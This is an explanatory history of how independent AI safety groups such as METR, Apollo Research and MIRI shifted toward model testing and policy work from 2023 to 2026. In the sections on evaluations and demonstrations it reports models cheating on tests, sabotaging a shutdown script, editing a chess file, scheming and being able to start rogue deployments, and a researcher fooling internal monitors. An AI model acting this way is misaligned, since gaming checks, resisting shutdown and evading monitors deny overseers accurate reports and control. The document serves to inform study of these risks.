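# Why independent AI safety nonprofits moved toward evaluations and policy work, 2023–2026

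## Independent AI safety groups and their work before 2023

AI safety is the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build those systems, and a smaller part happens in independent groups outside AI companies and governments. Their founders were particularly worried that AI more capable than people might cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Until about 2022, the best known of these groups mostly did technical research. Between 2023 and 2026, many of them shifted effort from that research to testing AI models, advising governments and campaigning.

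### Alignment and the case for alarm

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Developers build modern AI by adjusting a neural network over many rounds of training until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its aims down as rules. This makes alignment difficult because more than one aim can produce the same score. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Larsen and Lifland, 2022) gives an example from David Krueger's lab at the University of Cambridge. Researchers trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the top right corner. It had learned the wrong aim, which could not be detected from its training scores.

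The argument that advanced AI would be catastrophic by default depends on more than an AI having the wrong aim. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with money, computing power and freedom from interference, so a capable system with a wrong aim would have reason to acquire those things and to resist correction. People might also fail to notice in time. Companies align chatbots largely by having people rate answers and training the model towards the ones they like. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that this works for today's models but predicts that it will fail for superhuman ones, because people can't reliably supervise a system that outthinks them. A system clever enough to know it was in training could also behave well until it no longer had to. If it could overpower its makers, they would have no chance to try again.

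Each of those steps is open to dispute, and estimates of the danger, which rest on judgement, vary widely. Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals*, a fundraising page, cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Larsen put the risk of existential catastrophe near 70%, and Lifland near 45%. Although they worked on the same document, the two also had different timelines, or estimates of how many years remain before AI matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Larsen's median was about ten years and Lifland's was 25 to 30.

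### Four kinds of work

Foundational technical research is work on why and how AI systems come to have aims and abilities, and on what would make them safe in principle, rather than tests of today's models. One example is the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, took up in 2021. ARC's researchers want to train a model, the reporter, to tell people what the predictor, a powerful AI that models the world and acts on it, believes. The obvious method, rewarding the reporter for correct answers to questions people can already answer, can fail because the reporter can get every answer right by working out what a person would think is true. That differs from what the predictor believes when people are mistaken, which is when they most need the reporter. A solution would let developers detect a deceptive system by learning what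 it believes. In 2022, Larsen wasn't sure that a solution existed even in theory, but still ranked the problem among the most promising in the field.

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations measure whether it deceives or disobeys. By mid-2022, Beth Barnes was running a testing project at ARC, largely separate from the theorists. Her team studied whether a model could keep itself running on a rented server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself, which the team called autonomous replication. The testers broke such tasks into steps. At each step the model proposed several actions, and either a person or the model picked one, so the team could see where the model got stuck. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Barnes said the purpose was to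 check whether a potentially dangerous system is safe before it is released. Her team also hoped companies would promise that, once a model reached a certain level of capability, they would not train a larger one until the current model had also reached a certain level of alignment.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude. That made it a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests a model but doesn't belong to the model's developer or the developer's owners. An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Larsen thought it about 70% likely that capabilities would jump too fast for such tests to help. Even if capabilities grew more slowly, he expected it would be hard to get companies to slow down because of a bad result.

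Governance work is research and advice on laws, standards and international agreements for AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is a typical producer of this work. In a letter to supporters, CSET (2023) said it produces rigorous analysis that busy decision makers can use, on subjects such as trends in AI and cyber security.

Advocacy means trying to persuade the public or lawmakers to adopt a particular policy. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a March 2023 article in TIME to call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. An analyst at CSET might study the same moratorium and list its drawbacks without asking anyone to adopt it.

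Each kind of work has its own theory of change, the steps by which an organisation expects its work to reduce risk. ARC's theoretical research can reduce risk only if somebody solves the problem in time and developers use the solution. Capability tests depend on somebody with power over the model acting on the results.

The categories overlap in places, so any count of which groups moved depends on where one draws the lines. Interpretability, the effort to read a neural network's inner workings, is the hardest case to classify. In *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), the nonprofit FAR.AI classifies it as model evaluation, the "white-box" partner of tests that look only at outward behaviour. In December 2022, Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, published *[Redwood Research] Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing an explanation of how a network does something, rather than whether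 a model is dangerous. Researchers work out which internal signals should not matter if the explanation is right, replace them with signals from other inputs, and check whether the behaviour persists.

It makes sense to classify interpretability work by what it produces. Work that helps assess a particular model counts as evaluation, and work that aims to explain networks in general counts as foundational research. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists METR (the later name of Barnes's team) and Apollo Research under evaluations, but Goodfire and Transluce under interpretability. Counting Goodfire and Transluce as evaluators would nearly double the staff of the evaluators outside government.

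Research on verifying treaties is also hard to classify. If governments agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, each would want proof that the others were complying, and detecting a hidden run without exposing everybody's trade secrets is a hard engineering problem. The people working on it may well have done alignment theory a year earlier. But they produce methods for negotiators to include in agreements, so their research belongs with governance work, however technical it is.

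### Six groups in late 2022

Larsen and Lifland's survey, last edited in October 2022, describes the field well just before the shift toward evaluations and policy work, though the groups it covers did not endorse it. Its figures for group size are partly guesses, and some are in full-time equivalents (one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year).

- MIRI, which Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000, had 11 research staff, most of whom followed their own mathematical lines on the nature of goals and agency. Its leaders had declared their main research push largely a failure in December 2020, yet in 2022 they still thought policy even less hopeful than research, a ranking they reversed in 2023.
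- ARC, under Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, had three researchers split between latent knowledge and Barnes's tests. When Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, made ARC a grant in November 2022, it described only the alignment research and did not mention testing.
- Redwood Research had 12 to 15 research staff and worked on interpretability and on training models to be extremely reliable. In its main project it tried to build a system that would never continue a story with somebody getting hurt, and by its own account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* it fell short.
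- Conjecture, a London company with about 20 staff, worked on interpretability and on a theory of language models as simulators of many characters. In November 2022, eight months after it started, Conjecture (2022) published a retrospective admitting that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment.
- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco, had 7 to 10 FTEs and ran benchmarks, prize competitions and courses meant to draw mainstream machine-learning researchers into safety. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) gives its work as technical research and field-building, and by April 2023 Open Philanthropy had added advocacy to the description.
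- FAR.AI launched in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research, with perhaps nine people. *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research* offers outside researchers "a technical team as a service", and its early projects included attacks on KataGo, a superhuman Go-playing program.

Of the six, only ARC had a team devoted to testing models for dangerous abilities, and none had public campaigning as a main activity. CAIS came closest, but its outreach in 2022 was aimed at researchers. The six focused on technical work, while groups such as CSET and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain worked on governance.

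According to Conjecture's retrospective, the company's founders at first dismissed the idea that AI developers could coordinate. By November 2022, before the public launch of ChatGPT and before governments had shown much interest, they had changed their minds and were working on coordination directly.

### What charity law allowed

Except for Conjecture, these groups were American nonprofits. FAR.AI was not yet a separate legal entity. It operated as a project of an existing charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, according to the Fund for Alignment Research's job advertisement *Operations Manager* (2022). Such charities, known as 501(c)(3)s after a section of the US tax code, pay no income tax on their charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, the law bars them from campaigning for or against any candidate and restricts their lobbying.

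Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2021), a guide for nonprofits, defines lobbying as communication intended to influence specific legislation, and adds that much advocacy falls outside the definition, including attempts to influence the executive branch. A charity may therefore publish research on AI risk, brief officials and inform the public about the dangers as much as it likes, but asking senators to vote for a particular bill counts toward its lobbying limit.

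By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The IRS, the US tax agency, judges this case by case, based on the money and time spent, including volunteers' time. A charity that breaks the rule in a single year may lose its tax exemption, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe a tax themselves. According to the 2018 edition of Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby*, most advisers tell charities to keep lobbying within 3–5% of their activities because nobody has defined "substantial".

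Charities can replace this vague rule with a fixed cap on lobbying spending by filing a one-page form. Under the formula in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the cap is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million.

| Yearly spending on the mission | Lobbying cap | Share of spending |
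|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

A charity that exceeds its lobbying cap in one year pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that does so persistently over four years may lose its exemption. Companies have no such cap, including Conjecture and any public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Charities that want to lobby more usually work with a sister 501(c)(4) organisation, whose donors get no tax deduction.

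The law limited only lobbying for particular bills, so it did not restrict testing models or advising agencies. A group with a $5 million budget could still spend $400,000 a year on lobbying, enough to pay for a small team in Washington.

### Who paid

Money was a tighter constraint, because most of it came from a few people. McAleese's earlier *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated in January 2024, ranks Open Philanthropy as the largest funder and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the second largest. Open Philanthropy is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants to individuals, and in 2022 it got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy. By mid-2023, all five nonprofits listed above had taken Open Philanthropy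 grants.

Another large donor, the FTX Future Fund, was funded with wealth from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave AI safety projects an estimated $32 million between February and August 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and recipients had to return many of the later grants. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that long-term causes lost potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year in expected funding.

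Dependence on a few donors had already affected how people worked. Conjecture, whose investors included FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also sought money from the usual alignment donors. It complained in its retrospective that staff had spent months making their research legible to funders, which slowed the research down. Donors and recipients also shared office space. The Alignment Newsletter's *Survey on AI alignment* lists ARC, MIRI and Open Philanthropy among the organisations at Constellation, an office that Redwood ran in Berkeley. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, advised Barnes's testing project. Because of these ties, it is hard for outsiders to tell which side persuaded the other when a group and its main donor came to favour the same kind of work.

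One proposed explanation for the move toward evaluations and policy work is funder demand, meaning what donors choose to pay for, as their grants and calls for proposals show. The others are shorter timelines, growing pessimism about technical solutions, and new openings in governments and AI companies. These explanations are not mutually exclusive, and different ones may apply to different groups.

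The mix of work in a field can change because existing groups switch to different work or because new groups start out with different work. The explanations apply differently to the two cases, since a founder who starts a testing organisation in 2023 hasn't necessarily given up other work. Some cases are both. McAleese lists METR as founded in 2023, but its core team had been testing models inside ARC the year before.

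## Groups that moved into testing AI models

In 2023, METR went from being a project inside ARC, called ARC Evals, to an independent organisation. As ARC Evals, it described its work as early-stage and experimental, and said it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. It published its first report, on GPT-4 and Claude, on 17 March. According to METR's own record, the team announced on 19 September that it would leave ARC, and became a standalone nonprofit on 4 December under its present name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

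METR's next report on a particular model, GPT-4o, came out in August 2024, almost 17 months after the first. In between, METR proposed that AI companies tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, offered bounties for hard test tasks, and started hiring for a project on whether models could do AI research themselves. Reports then came quickly, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 up to September 2026. Developers took part in 12 of them. METR did the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement.

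METR was set up to test AI models, so it entered the field without giving up another research programme. Some of its staff did change fields, though. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped write Redwood's causal scrubbing method in 2022, is now on METR's technical staff. Moves like his do not show up in a count of organisations.

### How an outside evaluation works

An evaluator needs access to the model, and only the developer can provide access to an unreleased one. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals), the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. The railfree version matters because a model that refuses to attempt a hacking task scores the same as a model that can't do it. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 through an API, which lets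 outside programs send requests to a model. METR accepts free use of the models but no payment for this work. It needs no permission to test models that anybody can download, but it still has to find a hosting service that runs them correctly and keeps no copy of its private tasks.

In her 2023 talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes described how her team tested for the threat it had chosen, autonomous replication. The team wrote a little code that let a language model run commands and browse the internet, trained it further to use those tools, and put it in a realistic setting, such as a rented server where it could find some passwords. Then they checked whether it could do the subtasks that replication would require.

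Apollo Research, a London group that launched in 2023, focused on deception, in which a model looks aligned while hiding that it isn't. It planned to test the components of deception separately: whether a model has goals, whether it reasons about how to reach them, and whether it understands its own situation. Eliciting any one of these is less dangerous than eliciting a model that can actually deceive. By 2026, METR's work with companies was mostly about a different threat, that AI might speed up AI research and development so much that people lose track of it.

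The tasks take the most labour. METR's main suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can mark. METR measures how hard each task is by paying skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these times are probably too long, because contractors lack the background that someone doing the same job every day would have.

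A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers set it up badly. To rule out bad setup, METR first tries the model on a small practice set, where it chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and feeds results back to it) and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model on a larger, separate test set, so the testers can't tune their setup to the tasks that determine the result.

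METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory that takes a day, but machines break and tasks turn out to have faults, so the whole process takes at least one or two weeks. METR uses software and staff to find runs in which the model cheated, and several reviewers decide how to score them.

The last step is the report, and the developer usually has some input. METR drafted its summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report, but METR did not change its conclusions at their request.

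### What METR measured in 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the chance that the model succeeds is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The model then has a one-in-three chance at a four-hour task and an 80% chance at a half-hour one.

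The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

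METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard suite and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs with cheating.

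| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, it had no data on several of the long tasks, which left little evidence of where success starts to fall. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D, relying instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

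Besides dealing with cheating, METR was running out of hard tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it acknowledged that the latest models already failed relatively few of the new tasks. In May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but could not get one.

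In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a broader set of measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and others have no clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two results for tasks without a clear right answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential growth continued on tasks that a computer can check.

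METR has also changed what it examines. In January 2025 it argued that testing a model just before release was not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model could be dangerous while only its developer was using it. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR assessed companies instead, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment covered what the companies' own AI agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether anybody would stop them. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

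METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR had deeper access to a single company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

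### Apollo Research and its interpretability team

Apollo Research was new in 2023, so it too counts as a new entrant, but its people came from elsewhere in the field. It described its starting team of eight as having strong backgrounds in technical alignment research, and some of them continued that research. The founders expected that capable models would eventually fool any behavioural test, so auditors would also need to examine a model's internals. They thought interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the best models, so they set up separate teams for behavioural testing and interpretability and hoped to merge the two lines of work later.

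After a year, the evaluation side had the more visible results. It had built a demonstration for the UK government's AI Safety Summit in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived the people it was working for. The UK's AI Safety Institute had hired it to help build tests for deception, and OpenAI had used it to look for weaknesses in a service that lets customers train its models further. The staff had grown from 7 to 15 in about eight months.

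The interpretability team had published three papers by then. In its largest project, it tried to develop an entirely new framework and method in about nine months. The method, the Local Interaction Basis, was meant to pick out the parts of a network's internal activity that matter for its output and interact with each other as little as possible. Apollo Research (2024) acknowledged that the results were mostly negative and blamed itself for moving to large models before it was confident about small ones. It had also kept its interpretability work private for the first six months, out of concern that publishing would help others build more capable AI, and missed feedback as a result.

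By December 2024 Apollo Research had tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and found that several leading models could scheme, or covertly pursue a goal against their overseers' wishes, at least in test scenarios. Apollo's *18-month update* (2024) concludes that developers could no longer argue that their models were safe because they were unable to scheme. Apollo planned to test next whether models could do real damage by scheming, for example by sabotaging AI research, and then to test safeguards that would work even if a model was scheming.

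Interpretability was still a large part of Apollo's plan. One project tried to break a network's parameters, rather than its activity, into a small set of simple mechanisms, and it had worked on some deliberately simple test networks. Judging by its output, this was foundational research. A second project, whose output was close to evaluation, looked for signs of deception inside language models. Apollo's early view was that such detectors could serve as one layer of defence but weren't reliable enough alone. The third project was a proposal, commissioned by a large donor, for a programme to fund the whole field. Apollo wanted to become the main centre for interpretability outside the AI companies and was looking for a large funder to back it.

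That is the last of these updates to mention the interpretability team. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) covers scheming research, monitoring and governance, but does not mention an interpretability team. This omission is weaker evidence than an announcement would be, but the update is detailed enough to include a three-person office in San Francisco.

Apollo wrote that its research had shifted from testing models for scheming to what it calls the science of scheming, and that evaluations had also dropped to its second priority, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." It now studies whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. This is foundational research under almost any definition, though it relies heavily on evaluations for data. Apollo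 had thus lost one kind of research, grown as an evaluator, and then made a different kind of research its first priority.

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving Rethink Priorities, the charity that had hosted it since its launch, to become a public benefit corporation. It had raised this possibility in its launch announcement, along with a worry about the incentives that selling audits would create. Apollo raised a first round of investment led by the venture firm 50Y and hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it bought from the nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It reserved two board seats, the third and a future sixth, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had advised Apollo since 2024, took the third seat.

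Apollo's commercial product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write code. It can block or redirect an agent's undesirable actions as they happen, and customers can use it to review past runs and see what went wrong. The company kept the product team separate from its research arm and planned to continue using philanthropic money for governance and some of the research.

### Demonstrations, and research groups that added tests

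Palisade Research also moved into testing AI models. The nonprofit, led by Jeffrey Ladish, who had earlier worked on security at Anthropic, specialises in demonstrations. In October 2023 it showed that anyone with the published weights of Meta's Llama 2 could train away the model's refusals for under $200. In early 2025 its researchers told reasoning models to win at chess against a much stronger program, and OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded the position instead of playing on. That May they gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that a shutdown script would run before it finished. In 7 of 100 runs o3 sabotaged the script, even though they had told it to allow the shutdown.

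This kind of demonstration shows that a behaviour can happen. It gives much less information about how often the behaviour would happen in ordinary use, or about the upper limit of a model's abilities, which METR's suite is meant to measure.

Among the groups active in 2022, FAR.AI is the clearest example of a move into testing, though the move was partial. It continued its technical research and added a test of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence but would still try to persuade a user to endorse it. Google then built its own manipulation tests and changed the model.

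In 2026 FAR.AI was developing manipulation tests for a consortium working with the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act on the most capable models. The Office needed tests before its enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August. FAR.AI continued its research alongside this work. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and add a technical governance division. The group still described its work as foundational technical research.

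Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs short collaborative research projects, took on similar work for the EU AI Office through a six-month task force on manipulation. Because the task force was temporary, it is weak evidence of a lasting change of direction.

Redwood Research has also moved closer to evaluation. A Redwood employee and a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results in October 2026.

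## Groups that moved into policy and public campaigning

Among the groups that moved into policy and campaigning, MIRI changed the most. It was one of the oldest, having worked on the alignment problem since about 2003, while most of the groups that now test AI models were new in 2023. By 2025 MIRI's main activities were publicity and research on how to enforce a worldwide halt to AI development.

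### How MIRI changed its work

MIRI cut back its research before it had anything to replace it with. MIRI says it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began moving into communications and governance in 2023. In between, it looked for better plans, continued its existing programmes on a smaller scale and wrote up its views on AI risk. Its yearly spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to a low of $5.4 million in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so it can't explain why MIRI scaled back its research, but it may well explain the move into communications and governance.

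Yudkowsky wrote his TIME article in 2023. That autumn Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, became chief executive, and Nate Soares became president. Bourgon then took part in one of the US Senate's forums on AI. MIRI (2024) announced its new strategy in January 2024. The first objective was an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from careless or malicious users. The second was communications, mainly to support the first. Research came third because MIRI's leaders doubted that it could produce results in time without a halt. In January they called this ranking "likely", but MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described public communication and policy change as the "new top priority".

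Not everybody at MIRI agreed. In a footnote to the January announcement, a colleague named Lisa (presumably Lisa Thiergart, whom Bourgon thanks for help with the post) argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work to support regulation, such as work on safety standards, aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in AI companies. She did not expect much regulatory success within one to three years. MIRI did not adopt her order of priorities, but the Technical Governance Team it launched in 2024 does much of the work she asked for.

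In mid-2024 MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which had done mathematical research on goals and agency. MIRI's leaders had considered refocusing the team or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. At the end of 2025 MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research in-house. One of its researchers, Max Harms, works on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it.

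Critics inside the field found the split odd. A halt is useful because it gives people time to solve the problem, and MIRI was dropping researchers who were trying to solve it. The decision is partly explained by Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather see a halt followed by work on enhancing human intelligence, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Others at MIRI have more hope for technical work. Anyone who doubts that human enhancement will arrive soon has a stronger reason than MIRI's leaders to keep the theorists employed during a halt.

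### The argument for bluntness

MIRI (2024) explained its approach to campaigning on 29 May 2024. The objective was to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". (Frontier systems are the most capable ones.)

MIRI expected most bills meant to prevent extinction to end up as ineffective compromises, because lawmakers get things done by trading concessions. It thought they would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they came to believe that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI did not think a message softened to sound respectable would convince them, so it decided to say exactly what it thought, and accepted that in the short term some people would discount its views or stop inviting it.

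MIRI also claimed that many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with it in private and said something weaker in public. Outsiders can't easily check this, but if it is true, the groups in this field differ more in tactics than in beliefs.

The plan makes sense only if partial measures would do little good. If a law that only required companies to report dangerous capabilities would cut the risk by a tenth, getting it passed would be useful, and a group that lost access to lawmakers by being blunt would lose a chance to do that. MIRI left some room for a smaller step by asking governments and companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development if they later decide to.

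MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach policymakers' advisers, especially those with a national security background, and the general public, whose demands elected officials notice. It planned to start with material that would stay useful for years, including a new website and a short book, before putting more effort into the daily news. It would not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities, and it wanted a public face other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already a bottleneck.

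Staffing slowed the plan. MIRI wanted people who wrote very well, used only valid arguments and shared its view of the danger, and few candidates had all three qualities. It spent much of 2024 hiring and training, and produced little public work that year.

### The book and the campaign after it

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people at essentially everything) with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list, and Yudkowsky and Soares gave many interviews. MIRI (2025) reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned, so it is better understood as a campaign expense than as a source of income.

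In December 2025 MIRI counted about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. By March 2026 the team had grown from five people to 13 (MIRI, 2026). The figure of five presumably excludes Yudkowsky and Soares.

MIRI had expected to produce less new material in 2026 and to spend more time helping others use its existing work. But it also planned to respond more to the news, and this led to a lot of new material. In the spring its writers started AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary seven days a week. StopWatch covers jobs, privacy and other everyday concerns as well as extinction, in the hope that readers who come for the everyday topics will also listen to MIRI about extinction. MIRI also published an opinion piece in The Hill calling on the US government to lead a global halt.

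MIRI's position on protests has loosened a little. In 2024 it let staff attend them as individuals but put no resources into them. In March 2026 its newsletter advertised a march in San Francisco, organised by another group, Stop the AI Race, at which Soares planned to speak. The marchers wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit to pausing frontier research if every other major developer did the same. The June newsletter advertised a second march.

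MIRI went further in November 2026 with an advertising campaign made with the agency Don't Panic. It planned to show the film in cinemas and put up outdoor advertisements in New York. The campaign's message is that AI companies are exposing the public to a risk it never accepted. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, welcomed the spending but thought the film would persuade few newcomers, because it doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would threaten anyone, so viewers learn mainly that extinction would be bad. Another reader in the same discussion thought the film was fine. Still, the criticism points to a difficulty with moving from a book to a short film. MIRI's case has many steps, and in 2024 MIRI had insisted on hiring only people who would stick to valid arguments.

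### The Technical Governance Team

The Technical Governance Team studies how governments could carry out a halt if they agreed to one. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and restrict research that makes AI more dangerous, but people could continue to use today's AI systems.

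The agreement sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A limit on operations is easier to enforce than a limit on ability, because inspectors can estimate, without examining the model, how much computing a set of chips could have done. But it is crude, because a fixed limit becomes less strict if researchers find ways to get more ability from the same computing. In a December 2025 post, the team estimated that the computing needed to match an existing model's ability might be falling by a factor of up to 60 each year. Progress that fast would be a strong reason to restrict research as well as training.

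In the weeks around publication, the team wrote a series of posts answering objections that countries might cheat by running secret projects, or might refuse to join and build superintelligence themselves. It answered the second objection by comparing the agreement to a defensive military alliance, whose members act together against an outside threat.

Much of the work since then has been engineering. MIRI lists studies of whether somebody could hide a large training run by spreading it across many sites, and of how inspectors could monitor a data centre without learning its owner's secrets. One project examined interconnect limits, which restrict the speed of connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so these limits could let a data centre keep serving customers but stop it from training a new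 large model. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the limits.

The team also advises officials. It took part in the working groups for the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025. In November 2025 it commented on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Aaron Scher spoke on verification to the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General. The team hired Brian Abeyta, formerly Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council.

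Bourgon and Soares have done much of the face-to-face work with politicians. In late 2025 Bourgon testified to the Canadian House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics. MIRI summarised his testimony as a warning about the extreme risks of the race to build superintelligence. In early 2026 Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed US Senator Bernie Sanders.

MIRI's writers turn some of the technical work into short memos for policymakers. In one, updated on 13 October 2026, they collect statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures as evidence that China would negotiate. The memo addresses the objection that a halt would only hand the lead to China, though public statements are weak evidence of what a government would accept in a treaty. In another memo from that autumn, they argue that AI agents may soon be able to sustain themselves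 outside human control, so that nobody could simply unplug them. Around the same time, Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed a statement about the danger of extinction that Scher made on MIRI's behalf.

### What MIRI spends its money on

MIRI's December 2025 budget projection for 2026 shows how far it has moved. The figures are medians of a wide range and don't add up exactly because of rounding.

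| Function | Staff | Other costs | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $1.3 million | $1.2 million | $2.6 million | Running the organisation |
| Outreach | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $3.2 million | Communications and some governance work |
| Research | $2.1 million | $0.2 million | $2.3 million | Most governance work and a little alignment research |

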